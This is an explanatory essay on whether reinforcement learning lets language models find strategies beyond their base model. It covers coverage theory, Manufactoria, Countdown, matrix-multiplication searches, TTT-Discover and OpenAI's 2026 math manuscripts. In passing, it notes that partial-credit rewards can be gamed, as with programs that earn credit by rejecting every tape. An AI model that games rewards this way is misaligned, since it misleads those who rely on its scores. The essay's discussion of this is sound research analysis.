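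This is the kind of discovery Setlur and Kumar mean. It requires a model that checks solutions better than it produces them, and a length limit high enough to allow retries. A short limit would cut off the longer chains, so training would mostly improve the first try.

### How much one attempt can teach

Even successful attempts provide little information for training. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described reinforcement learning as "sucking supervision through a straw". A model may work for a minute or more, but training then reduces the whole attempt to one number and applies that number to every token.

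Information theory gives the width of the straw. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information.

| Chance of success | Bits per attempt | Attempts needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 12 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 47,000 |

The formula does not depend on the length of the attempt, so a 10,000-token solution yields no more information than a 10-token one. A demonstration provides far more. If the model would write a particular solution once in a million attempts, showing it that solution provides log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits.

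Karpathy calls reinforcement learning "terrible", but adds that imitation was much worse and that a model trained on rewards can "discover solutions that a human might never come up with". His complaint is that this discovery is inefficient. Rewarding every step would give the model more feedback, but he sees no obvious way to automate partial credit so that a model couldn't learn to game it.

### Why the base model sets the price

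Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, asked whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid this search. They use the same objective as the reweighting formula, with its penalty β for leaving the base model. Again p(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, and q*(y) is the probability under the best possible trained model. Their coverage coefficient is

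C = max q*(y)/p(y),

where the maximum runs over all problems and answers. If the best model gives a solution half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000. Roughly speaking, C is the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a good one turns up by chance.

The theory counts drawing answers from a model separately from checking them for reward. It also assumes a simple kind of training that adjusts only the weights θ on d numbers, called features, that describe each answer. Then q(y) is proportional to p(y) exp(θ·φ(y)/β), where φ(y) is the list of features for answer y. Such training is similar to training only the last layer of a language model.

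The main theorem concerns any algorithm that reliably gets close to the best score whenever the weights and features have length at most 1, rewards differ by at most 1, the coverage coefficient is at most C*, and there are at most Y possible answers. Such an algorithm must either check at least Y/8 answers or draw a number of samples of at least the order of

min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C*}.

Checking Y/8 answers is brute force, and Y is astronomically large for text of any real length. The other bound has three terms. The first is the number of samples needed to guess the right weights directly. The second comes from the penalty for moving away from the base model, which limits how far even the best model can raise any probability. The third is coverage, C*. With β = 0.02 and 125,000 features, the first two terms are both about 70 billion, so if C* is a million, the bound is on the order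 of a million samples.

In the proof, one good answer is hidden among many bad ones. An algorithm must either find that answer by sampling from the base model or search blindly for weights that make it likely. Foster and colleagues let the algorithm sample from any version of the model, so the bound applies to more than the simplest forms of trial and error.

The same paper also describes an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few reward checks no matter how poor the coverage is. It draws many answers from the base model and initially checks only pairs that differ in ways it has not yet explored. The number of answers it must draw still grows with C. Better exploration can therefore save a lot of time or money when checking is slow or expensive, but it still has to search for answers that the base model rarely writes.

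*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for simplified language models. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, a version of the usual training method can make that answer nearly certain, using a number of reward checks that grows roughly as 1/α. The number of checks needed to go beyond the answers the base model covers may grow exponentially with the length of the answer.

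According to both papers, exploring or rewarding the parts of an answer separately can avoid this problem. If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each right one time in ten, finding the whole solution by chance takes about 10^20 attempts. With reliable feedback after every step, each step would take ten attempts on average, so the whole solution would take about 200. Foster and colleagues prove a result of this kind only under an extra assumption about the form of the best model.

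These theorems describe worst cases. The hidden-answer proof uses a single problem, so nothing learned elsewhere can help, whereas a real model uses the same weights for thousands of problems. The theorems still settle part of the dispute, because they show that when the only signal is a check of the final answer and nothing else points towards the solution, the problem and the base model set the limit, and no change of training recipe within this framework removes it. Developers can change these conditions by choosing other problems or providing other signals.

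### Problems just out of reach

The choice of problems matters a great deal. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch so that the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue who led the study of repeated sampling.) The problems were chains of arithmetic told as stories about, for instance, a zoo or a school. The researchers pretrained models with 100 million weights on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also right, which rules out lucky guesses.

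On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42%. Training that started with problems far beyond the base model's range did not produce these gains. Zhang and colleagues call the 11 to 14 operation range the model's "edge of competence". They suggest this is why studies using familiar mathematics find only sharpening, while studies using unfamiliar puzzles find new abilities.

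In a second experiment, pretraining covered one story setting thoroughly but included only the simplest, two-operation problems from another. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to it, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems came from that setting. With 1%, the skill carried over even to problems with 20 operations. This fits the coverage theory, since a small amount of pretraining data from the second setting determined whether reinforcement learning succeeded there, though the 1% threshold may not apply to large models with broad pretraining.

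The gains are longer chains of known operations. Zhang and colleagues also report that correct solutions to harder problems had structures less like those in the well-covered setting, which they take as a sign of novel reasoning. But a harder problem may require a different structure, and a solution was graded correct only if its structure matched the problem's, so the model did not necessarily invent anything.

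### Partial credit

Sun and colleagues started with harder problems, ones their model never solved. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots according to the coloured tape each one carries. The factory can remove a colour from the front of the tape, add one to the end, and route the robot accordingly. They invented a text language for writing factories, so no model could have seen solutions in that form during pretraining. In the group of problems they studied most closely, the factory has to accept robots whose tapes contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

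Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned, failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test problems. By the 3/n rule, 12,800 failures imply an average success rate of at most about 1 in 4,000. The researchers tried three ways of training it:

- Rewarding only programs that passed every test led nowhere.
- Rewarding the share of tests passed helped for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.
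- Starting with the share of tests passed and then switching to the all-or-nothing reward worked. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the rate rose abruptly, to nearly 100%.

The second method may have stalled because partial credit can reward programs that don't lead to a complete solution. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where rejecting is correct. Switching to the stricter reward once a few complete solutions begin to appear removes the credit for such programs.

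The curve alone doesn't establish that the model discovered the key strategy at the late jump, as Sun and colleagues describe it. They call the jump "grokking", a term for a network suddenly generalising long after it has memorised its training examples. The model may have found the strategy hundreds of steps earlier. With 768 attempts per step, a success rate of only 0.1% yields about three successes every four steps. Each success makes later ones more likely, and this compounding growth looks flat for a long time before it appears to take off.

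*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that partial credit did not help on a task the base model could not solve. It tested four training methods, two of which gave partial credit by estimating the value of intermediate steps, and none ever earned a reward. All four succeeded on an easier version that the base model solved about 20% of the time. The apparent conflict with Manufactoria arises because the two studies measured progress differently. The two partial-credit methods scored a partial solution by having the model finish it many times and counting the correct results, so if the model never finished correctly, every partial solution scored zero. Manufactoria's tests run on the program itself, so they can distinguish a poor program from a slightly better one before any program is fully correct.

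Setlur and Kumar report a result between these extremes from their earlier work. Models trained with rewards for progress solved many problems that a fine-tuned model had failed in 256 attempts, whereas models trained with rewards for final answers rarely did. But a model that fails a problem 256 times could still have a success rate of about 1%, so there might still be some progress to measure.

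Even with direct partial credit, the share of tests passed on a harder group of Manufactoria problems rose only slightly before stalling, and no program passed every test. Sun and colleagues also trained a model to write simulations of bouncing balls. It learned to combine features it had practised separately, solving 60% to 70% of some new combinations. But it still solved almost none of the cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball that repeats exactly the same path.

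### How training narrows the search

Coverage also changes during training, often for the worse. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown to find out where variety disappears, because a program can list every solution to a puzzle. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. Both solutions begin with "4 ×", so they share an entrance, the paper's term for the first number and operation. Other solutions have different entrances.

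Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO, and sampled 320 answers per puzzle. In the first 50 steps, the share of all valid solutions that the model found rose from 9.7% to 33.7%, largely because the untrained model seldom wrote answers in a valid format. Between steps 50 and 275, that share fell to 11.1%, while accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. (Their paper describes the rise in accuracy as more than fiftyfold, which does not match its own table.) In a separate GRPO run on an already fine-tuned model, the share of solutions found also fell later in training.

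The loss was concentrated at the start of the solution. On valid solutions, the average probability that the PPO model gave to a token before the first operation fell by a factor of about 90, compared with 1.3 for later tokens. For entrances it now rarely used, the model produced a valid solution 1.8% of the time unaided and 21.2% of the time when the researchers supplied the first number and operation. Earlier in training, the figure with the same help was 11.3%, so the model became better at completing these solutions even as it began them less often.

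This part of the limit comes from the training recipe. Mixing some of the weights from step 50 back into the model's late layers let it find a 37% larger share of solutions with no loss of accuracy. On longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li found that carrying out the solution became a second obstacle, so restoring lost openings would not be enough there.

Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, tried to keep alternative strategies available during training. They grouped a base model's attempts by similarities in its internal activity and kept five strategies that a short written instruction could reliably bring out. On any one problem, the model relied mostly on a single strategy. When a first group of attempts had all failed, switching to the best alternative solved more problems than continuing as before. This comparison favors switching because the researchers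 identified the best alternative with hindsight, whereas their training method has to choose without hindsight.

For each problem, the method makes two attempts with the plain prompt and two with each of the five instructions. It then divides an average of ten more attempts among the options most likely to produce both successes and failures. Finally, it trains the model to write the successful solutions without being given the instruction.

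On problems that the base model had failed 16 times, the resulting model solved 26%, compared with 17% after ordinary GRPO and 19% with a fixed set of randomly chosen prompts. Sixteen failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 17%, so the base model could already solve some of these problems occasionally, but that should help all three methods equally. Overall accuracy improved modestly, with the 7-billion-weight model averaging 36.9% on mathematics, compared with 34.6% after GRPO and 33.9% before training.

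Cui and colleagues conclude that a group of failures can occur because the model chose a poor strategy rather than because it lacked the ability. The model already had the strategies, as in the finite-field experiments. The timing of instructions also seems to matter. Zhou and Li found that asking a trained model to use a different method did not restore the lost variety, and Cui and colleagues observed that some instructions stop working during ordinary training before the model has learned to use the strategy on its own.

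### Whether help counts as demonstration

Several of these successes depended on people writing the tests, choosing the sequence of problems or supplying part of a solution. If that help counts as a demonstration, reinforcement learning did not find those strategies without one.

Giving the model the opening of a solution is arguably a demonstration, because the opening can contain most of the information needed to solve the problem. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, so it solves the problem about once in a million attempts. Given the first 15 steps, it succeeds once in 32 attempts, and a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 22% of the time. Finding the whole solution takes 20 bits of information, and the hint supplies 15 of them. In *Off-Context GRPO*, supplying the opening of a solution raised the average reward on hard MATH problems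 from 0.091 with no hint to 0.790 with the longest hint.

A curriculum can also contain hidden hints, because a researcher who knows which practice problems will help already knows something about the solution. Before the main Manufactoria problems, Sun and colleagues trained some models on matching colour patterns and others on treating colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The two tasks were about equally difficult, but only pattern matching led to success on the main problems.

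However, the system doesn't learn to imitate much of this help. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a method that gives the model the opening of a correct solution but never trains it to reproduce that opening. The method rewards what the model writes next, and the model also improves on the same problems without the hint. Tests can provide even less information about how to solve a problem. For example, someone can check whether a program has sorted a list without knowing a fast way to sort. Zhang and colleagues propose choosing problems that the model fails when given one attempt but solves when given many, and repeating the selection as the model improves. This would produce a curriculum without anyone having to understand the solutions, much as self-play did in Go.

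The better question is what the helper had to know.

| Help | What the helper must have | Can the strategy be new to the helper? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that give partial credit | A way to check results | Yes |
| Problems chosen by the model's success rate | A way to check answers | Yes |
| Problems chosen for their similarity to the target | An idea of which skills the target needs | Yes, but the choice may give much of it away |
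| An instruction to use a strategy | A description of the strategy | No, though its use on a given problem can be |
| The opening of a solution | A correct solution | Not the strategy used in that solution, but the model may find another way to finish |

By this standard, the model in the Manufactoria experiment learned its strategy without a demonstration, because the tests would have been the same if nobody had known how to write the programs. But humans could have demonstrated the strategy. Recognising a sequence one colour at a time is a standard exercise in computer science, and anyone who had learned the game's language could have written out the answer.

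## New algorithms and proofs, and what reinforcement learning contributed

Since 2022, computer programs have found previously unknown algorithms and proofs. Human demonstrations could not have contained these results, but reinforcement learning did not necessarily produce them. A model trained purely by imitation can outperform everyone it imitates, and a search program can find new algorithms without learning anything. Most of the systems behind the famous results combine imitation, search and reinforcement learning, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

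### Imitation that beats its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on records of online chess games. The models learned only to predict the next character in a record and never received a reward for winning. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. When the researchers set the sampling temperature close to zero, so that a model nearly always played its most probable move, the first two models played at a rating of about 1,500.

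Suppose that in one position each player finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. A perfect imitator would also find the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, exact imitation can never beat the best of the players it copies. But sampling at a temperature of 1/4 raises each probability to the fourth power and then rescales them, which increases the best move's probability to 97.7%. The model in effect takes a majority vote, and the best move wins because different players blunder in different ways.

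A vote can also combine the strengths of specialists. One player might always find the right move in openings but pick at random among 20 moves in endgames, while another has the opposite strengths. A model that copies both equally gives the right endgame move a probability of 52.5% and each of the other 19 moves 2.5%. At a low temperature, the model plays both phases almost perfectly and beats both players.

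The method fails when most people make the same mistake. If 60% of players fall into a trap and 40% avoid it, a temperature of 1/4 cuts the chance of the right move from 40% to about 16%. AlphaGo's model estimated that hardly any human would play move 37, and a low temperature would make such a move even rarer.

The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that a 1,500-rated player differs from a 2,000-rated one in more than carelessness. In common positions, the stronger group's choices were indeed less varied. The researchers also warn that removing errors does not show that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

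So a model can outperform its demonstrators without having learned anything from a reward. A solution that appears in no human record is better evidence that reinforcement learning contributed, although search can also produce such solutions.

### Three ways to multiply matrices

Multiplying small matrices is a good test case because several quite different methods have set records on it. The schoolbook method for two 2 × 2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use only seven, by multiplying well-chosen sums of entries and adding and subtracting the products. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the saving compounds. If two 4 × 4 matrices are each split into four 2 × 2 blocks, multiplying them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64.

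If a scheme multiplies n × n matrices with R multiplications, applying it recursively to large N × N matrices takes time proportional to N raised to the power logₙ R. Strassen's scheme gives a power of about 2.81, and a 4 × 4 scheme with 47 multiplications would give about 2.78.

The count depends on the arithmetic. In arithmetic modulo 2, the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0, so an unwanted term that appears twice cancels out. A scheme that relies on this may not work for ordinary numbers. The 4 × 4 records of 47 and 48 belong to different kinds of arithmetic, although people often treat them as steps in a single competition.

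*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's AlphaTensor, a program based on AlphaZero that treats the search for an algorithm as a game. The position is a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products are still missing from the answer. On each move, the program chooses one multiplication, subtracts its contribution from the table and loses one point. It wins when only zeros remain, so a game won in 47 moves gives a correct algorithm with 47 multiplications. For most matrix sizes of interest, each step has more than 10^12 possible moves, so the program samples candidates from its network and uses a tree search to compare them.

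AlphaTensor also learned partly by imitation. Breaking a table down into a few moves is hard, but building one from random moves is easy, so the researchers built five million tables this way. They trained the network to reproduce the moves behind these tables, alongside its training on its own games. The mixture did substantially better than either kind of training alone. None of the demonstrations was made to solve the matrix problem, so imitation helped AlphaTensor find an answer that nobody had shown it.

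Kauers and Moosbauer (2022), in *Flip Graphs for Matrix Multiplication*, matched the 4 × 4 result with no neural network at all. Their program starts from the schoolbook method and rewrites two multiplications at a time. Let a ⊗ b ⊗ c mean "multiply a by b and add the product to the entries c of the answer". If two multiplications share the factor a, the program can use the identity

a ⊗ b ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c′ = a ⊗ (b + b′) ⊗ c + a ⊗ b′ ⊗ (c′ − c).

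Both sides need two multiplications, so a single rewrite saves nothing. After many random rewrites, though, some multiplications happen to be in a form that the program can combine, which eliminates one. For example, if a·b and a·b′ are now used in the same place, the single product a·(b + b′) replaces both. The program can make 100 million random rewrites within minutes.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works differently again. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, put language models inside an evolutionary search:

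1. A user supplies a starting program and a function that scores programs automatically.
2. The system selects earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
3. One of two Gemini 2.0 models proposes changes to the code.
4. The system runs and scores the new program, and promising ones go back into the database.

AlphaEvolve developed a search algorithm in this way, and that algorithm found the scheme for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers (numbers that may include a multiple of √−1).

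| Method | Matrices | Arithmetic | Best count before | Count reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor | 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 49 | 47 |
| Random rewriting of the schoolbook method | 4 × 4 | Modulo 2 | 47 | 47 |
| AlphaTensor | 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 98 | 96 |
| Random rewriting of the schoolbook method | 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 96 | 97 |
| Random rewriting of AlphaTensor's scheme | 5 × 5 | Modulo 2 | 96 | 95 |
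| AlphaTensor | 4 × 5 by 5 × 5 | Ordinary numbers | 80 | 76 |
| AlphaEvolve | 4 × 4 | Complex numbers | 49 | 48 |

Reinforcement learning was the first to reach 47 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices, but it was evidently not necessary. Kauers and Moosbauer started from the schoolbook method and rewrote it at random, matching or beating the best known counts for every matrix size up to 5 × 5, except 5 × 5 itself. They had the advantage of knowing from AlphaTensor that 47 was possible, and their procedure requires a target count, but it used no part of AlphaTensor's 4 × 4 scheme.

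The 5 × 5 case is more favourable to AlphaTensor. Random rewriting of the schoolbook method stopped at 97 multiplications, while rewriting AlphaTensor's scheme gave 95 within seconds, so AlphaTensor had found a good starting point that the random search had missed. Improved versions of the rewriting search later broke the 5 × 5 record again, according to *GPU-Accelerated Search for Fast Matrix Multiplication over 𝔽₂* (2026). *Consequences of the Moosbauer-Poole Algorithms* (Kauers and Wood, 2025) gives the later counts as 93 for 5 × 5 and 153 for 6 × 6, and these schemes work in any of the kinds of arithmetic above.

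Other researchers have improved on AlphaEvolve's scheme. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removes the need for complex numbers. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version that uses 48 multiplications and 204 other operations and works in any arithmetic where one can divide by 2. This includes ordinary fractions but not arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 equals zero.

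AlphaEvolve's search never changes the weights of its language models, so reinforcement learning could only have contributed earlier, when Google trained Gemini. Novikov and colleagues observed that the system does better with stronger models. That doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because stronger models may also be larger and have better pretraining data.

### An answer or a strategy

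A scheme with 47 multiplications is a single answer rather than a strategy. AlphaTensor came closer to a strategy in multiplying a vector by a skew-symmetric matrix. In such a matrix, each entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above the diagonal. AlphaTensor found efficient schemes for sizes 3 to 6. Fawzi and colleagues noticed a pattern in these schemes and proved that it extends to every size n, using (n − 1)(n + 2)/2 multiplications. Earlier methods needed about n², so the new one takes roughly half as many for large matrices.

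AlphaEvolve's results also depend heavily on what people already knew. In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), researchers started from an optimisation program and used AlphaEvolve to modify it, which improved a theoretical bound on how fast very large matrices can be multiplied. They then certified the bound separately with exact fractions, so the gain cannot be a rounding error. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and in most cases it rediscovered the best known solution. These rediscoveries show that the search is effective, but they may also reflect the language models' training data.

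In 2023, DeepMind's AlphaDev used an approach like AlphaTensor's to build short sorting routines one processor instruction at a time. People often claim that GPT-4 reproduced one of AlphaDev's improvements from a prompt alone, but this is unconfirmed. Testing it would require care, because asking for one fewer instruction already reveals that a shorter routine exists. Even success without that hint would show only that GPT-4 could find the improvement, and OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train GPT-4.

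### Training on the problem itself

In some systems, the role of reinforcement learning is much better documented. AlphaProof was part of the DeepMind effort that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* that when AlphaProof is given a test problem, it uses a language model to generate easier related problems, then trains on them by reinforcement learning.

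This avoids two weaknesses of ordinary RLVR. A proof with a false step earns no reward, and the program can still earn reward on the easier problems when it cannot solve the original. However, human contestants and problem-setters had solutions to the Olympiad problems, so solving them does not require a strategy that people could not demonstrate.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained a model on a single unsolved problem while the model was trying to solve it. Their method, TTT-Discover, uses OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. The model makes 512 attempts in each of 50 training steps, or 25,600 in all, which costs about $500. Each attempt receives a numerical score, such as the speed of a program, so the model can learn from attempts that fall short of the record.

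The method differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in two ways. Most attempts start from a good earlier solution instead of from nothing. The program chooses which one with a rule like AlphaGo's, balancing the best score reached from that solution against how seldom it has been tried. The training objective also favours exceptional attempts over a high average. For a reward R, it maximises

log E[exp(βR)],

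where E is the average over attempts and a larger β gives more weight to the best ones. Suppose a safe approach always earns 1, while a risky one earns 3 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0. The safe approach has the higher average, 1 against 0.3. With β = 4, though, the objective gives the safe approach 4 and the risky one about 9.7, so training favours the risky one. This makes sense when the aim is to find one record-breaking solution and the failures cost little.

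To separate the effects of training and search, the researchers ran several versions on a programming competition task: speeding up a calculation used in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. Every version had the same number of attempts. The table gives the best running time for each in microseconds (millionths of a second). The fastest human program took 1,371 microseconds.

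| | Every attempt starts from nothing | Attempts build on earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Training on the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Training that favours the best attempts | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Search without training accounted for most of the improvement but did not beat the human program. Ordinary reinforcement learning added very little, with or without search. The special objective did little by itself, but combined with search it cut the time by a further 42% and beat the human record.

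Even in an experiment as clean as this one, no single percentage of the saving can be credited to reinforcement learning. Adding the special training before the search saves 78 millionths of a second, or 2% of the total saving. Adding it after the search saves 858 millionths, or 21%, because training helps much more when the model has good solutions to build on. Luck could also account for some of the differences, since the comparison reports the best program from each run and does not show how much the result would vary between repeated runs.

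The balance was different on other tasks. In the minimum overlap problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, one splits the whole numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B. For each k, one counts the pairs with a in A, b in B and a − b = k. The aim is to make the largest count as small as possible. With the numbers 1 to 4, the sets {1, 4} and {2, 3} produce four different differences, so the largest count is 1. The sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} produce the difference −2 twice, so the largest count is 2. Mathematicians divide the smallest possible largest count by n and want to know the limit of this ratio as n grows.

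| Source of the upper bound | Bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Best human result | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | 0.380924 |
| An open version of AlphaEvolve with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380965 |
| 25,600 independent attempts by gpt-oss-120b, with no training | 0.380906 |
| TTT-Discover with gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 |

Repeated sampling alone beat AlphaEvolve's record by three-eighths as much as TTT-Discover did. Some of the rest of TTT-Discover's improvement may come from reusing earlier solutions, but the researchers did not report separate tests of search and training on this problem. The result for the open version of AlphaEvolve is weak evidence of what search can do, because its long prompts left the model too little room to finish many of its answers.

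TTT-Discover did not always set a record. It failed to beat AlphaEvolve on another of the mathematical inequalities and did no better than the best human entries in a second competition for fast programs. On a task in cell biology, the open version of AlphaEvolve came close to TTT-Discover without training. It scored 0.70 and 0.71 on two datasets, while TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and 0.73.

These comparisons measure only the contribution of training on the particular problem. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to reason before the experiments began, so every row includes any benefit from reinforcement learning at that stage.

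Training on a single problem can also narrow the search. *CURIO* (2026) adds a curiosity reward to this kind of training. On the Erdős problem and a circle-packing problem, its programs were more varied than TTT-Discover's at every stage shown. That fits the loss of variety in longer training runs on Countdown, though more varied programs do not necessarily give better solutions.

### What experts made of the solutions

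Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as any solution that scores higher than the previous best. This definition is reasonable for engineering, but it does not require a new idea. Their method could meet it by adjusting a known solution in the sixth decimal place.

The new solution to the overlap problem is asymmetric and has 600 steps, so it differs substantially from AlphaEvolve's symmetric solution with 95. The program that found it used gradient descent, random hill climbing and simulated annealing, all standard optimisation methods. Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the result, wrote that it is straightforward to verify that the function improves the bound. He assessed the result's correctness and importance, but not whether the method is original.

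The competition's organisers described the strategy behind the fast program as "similar to the current best human solutions" but better executed, because it combined more operations than most human entries did. Eric Sun, who reviewed the biology result, called the change to the existing method simple and consistent with its underlying approach. He also cautioned that a higher benchmark score may not lead to new biological insight.

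These reviews suggest that the solutions came more from combining known techniques and executing them better than from discovering unfamiliar strategies. But the reviews cover only a few solutions, and a combination of known techniques can still be new, as in much of human mathematics.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

Proofs of open conjectures could provide stronger evidence, because experts can compare the argument in a proof with earlier ones. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical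 computer science, but mathematicians had not confirmed the proof.

Some of the manuscripts have been checked much more thoroughly than others. About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A Lean proof practically rules out a faulty step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's estimate that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification.

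Errors appeared quickly. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 more. Fakti reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problem, but Infobae credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

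If most of the results hold up, they will be new to humans in a much stronger sense than a small numerical improvement. Someone still has to check that each problem was open. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found solutions that were already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution.

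A harder dispute about origins concerns a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI announced the solution in September 2026. According to OpenAI, as reported by Mint, the model worked on it for about 88 hours, and formalising and checking it took 17 more. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, part of the strategy would have come from people, however the model was trained. Checking that the proof is correct cannot settle the dispute, because the proof could be correct wherever its ideas came from.

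### Whether the proofs contain new methods

Mathematicians have so far said more about the correctness and presentation of the manuscripts than about the originality of their methods, partly because some are very hard to read. Melissa Lee wrote that a senior colleague could not make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI rubbish. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at and found that they cited other authors better. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the publication of the manuscripts began a new era for mathematics.

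These comments don't establish whether the model invented a method or combined existing ones. To find out, a specialist would have to identify the key step in a proof and search the literature for it. Lean can't settle the question because it checks only whether a proof is correct. An unreadable proof may contain a new idea or a long chain of familiar steps that nobody had the patience to try.

Choosing the problem may also be part of the discovery. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. They suggested to Scientific American that the model posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine on this point. If the model did choose them, it may have favoured questions it was likely to answer, which would make its success rate hard to compare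 with a human's.

OpenAI released summaries of some of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power it used and statistics on how many problems it tried. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. International Business Times Australia reports that OpenAI did not name the model and, citing Scientific American, that it did not publish the prompts. None of the released material shows what the model could prove before reinforcement learning. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would give a better idea of its abilities but still not show which stage of training produced them.

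### How to isolate reinforcement learning

A company that has kept the earlier versions of its model could make a direct comparison:

1. Save the model after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.
2. Give all three versions the same open problems, with the same tools, search procedure and computing budget.
3. Check every proof in Lean, and publish the failures along with the successes.
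4. Continue the supervised fine-tuning of a fourth copy for as much computation as the reinforcement learning used, so that extra training alone cannot explain the difference.

When researchers compare a trained model with a base model, it matters most that both use the same search procedure and budget. If the trained model thinks for three hours and the base model answers once, the comparison would credit reinforcement learning with whatever the extra time contributed. Each model should also have prompts suited to it, because R1-Zero's prompt made some base models look much worse than they were. Researchers should repeat the runs, since a single proof may be a lucky find.

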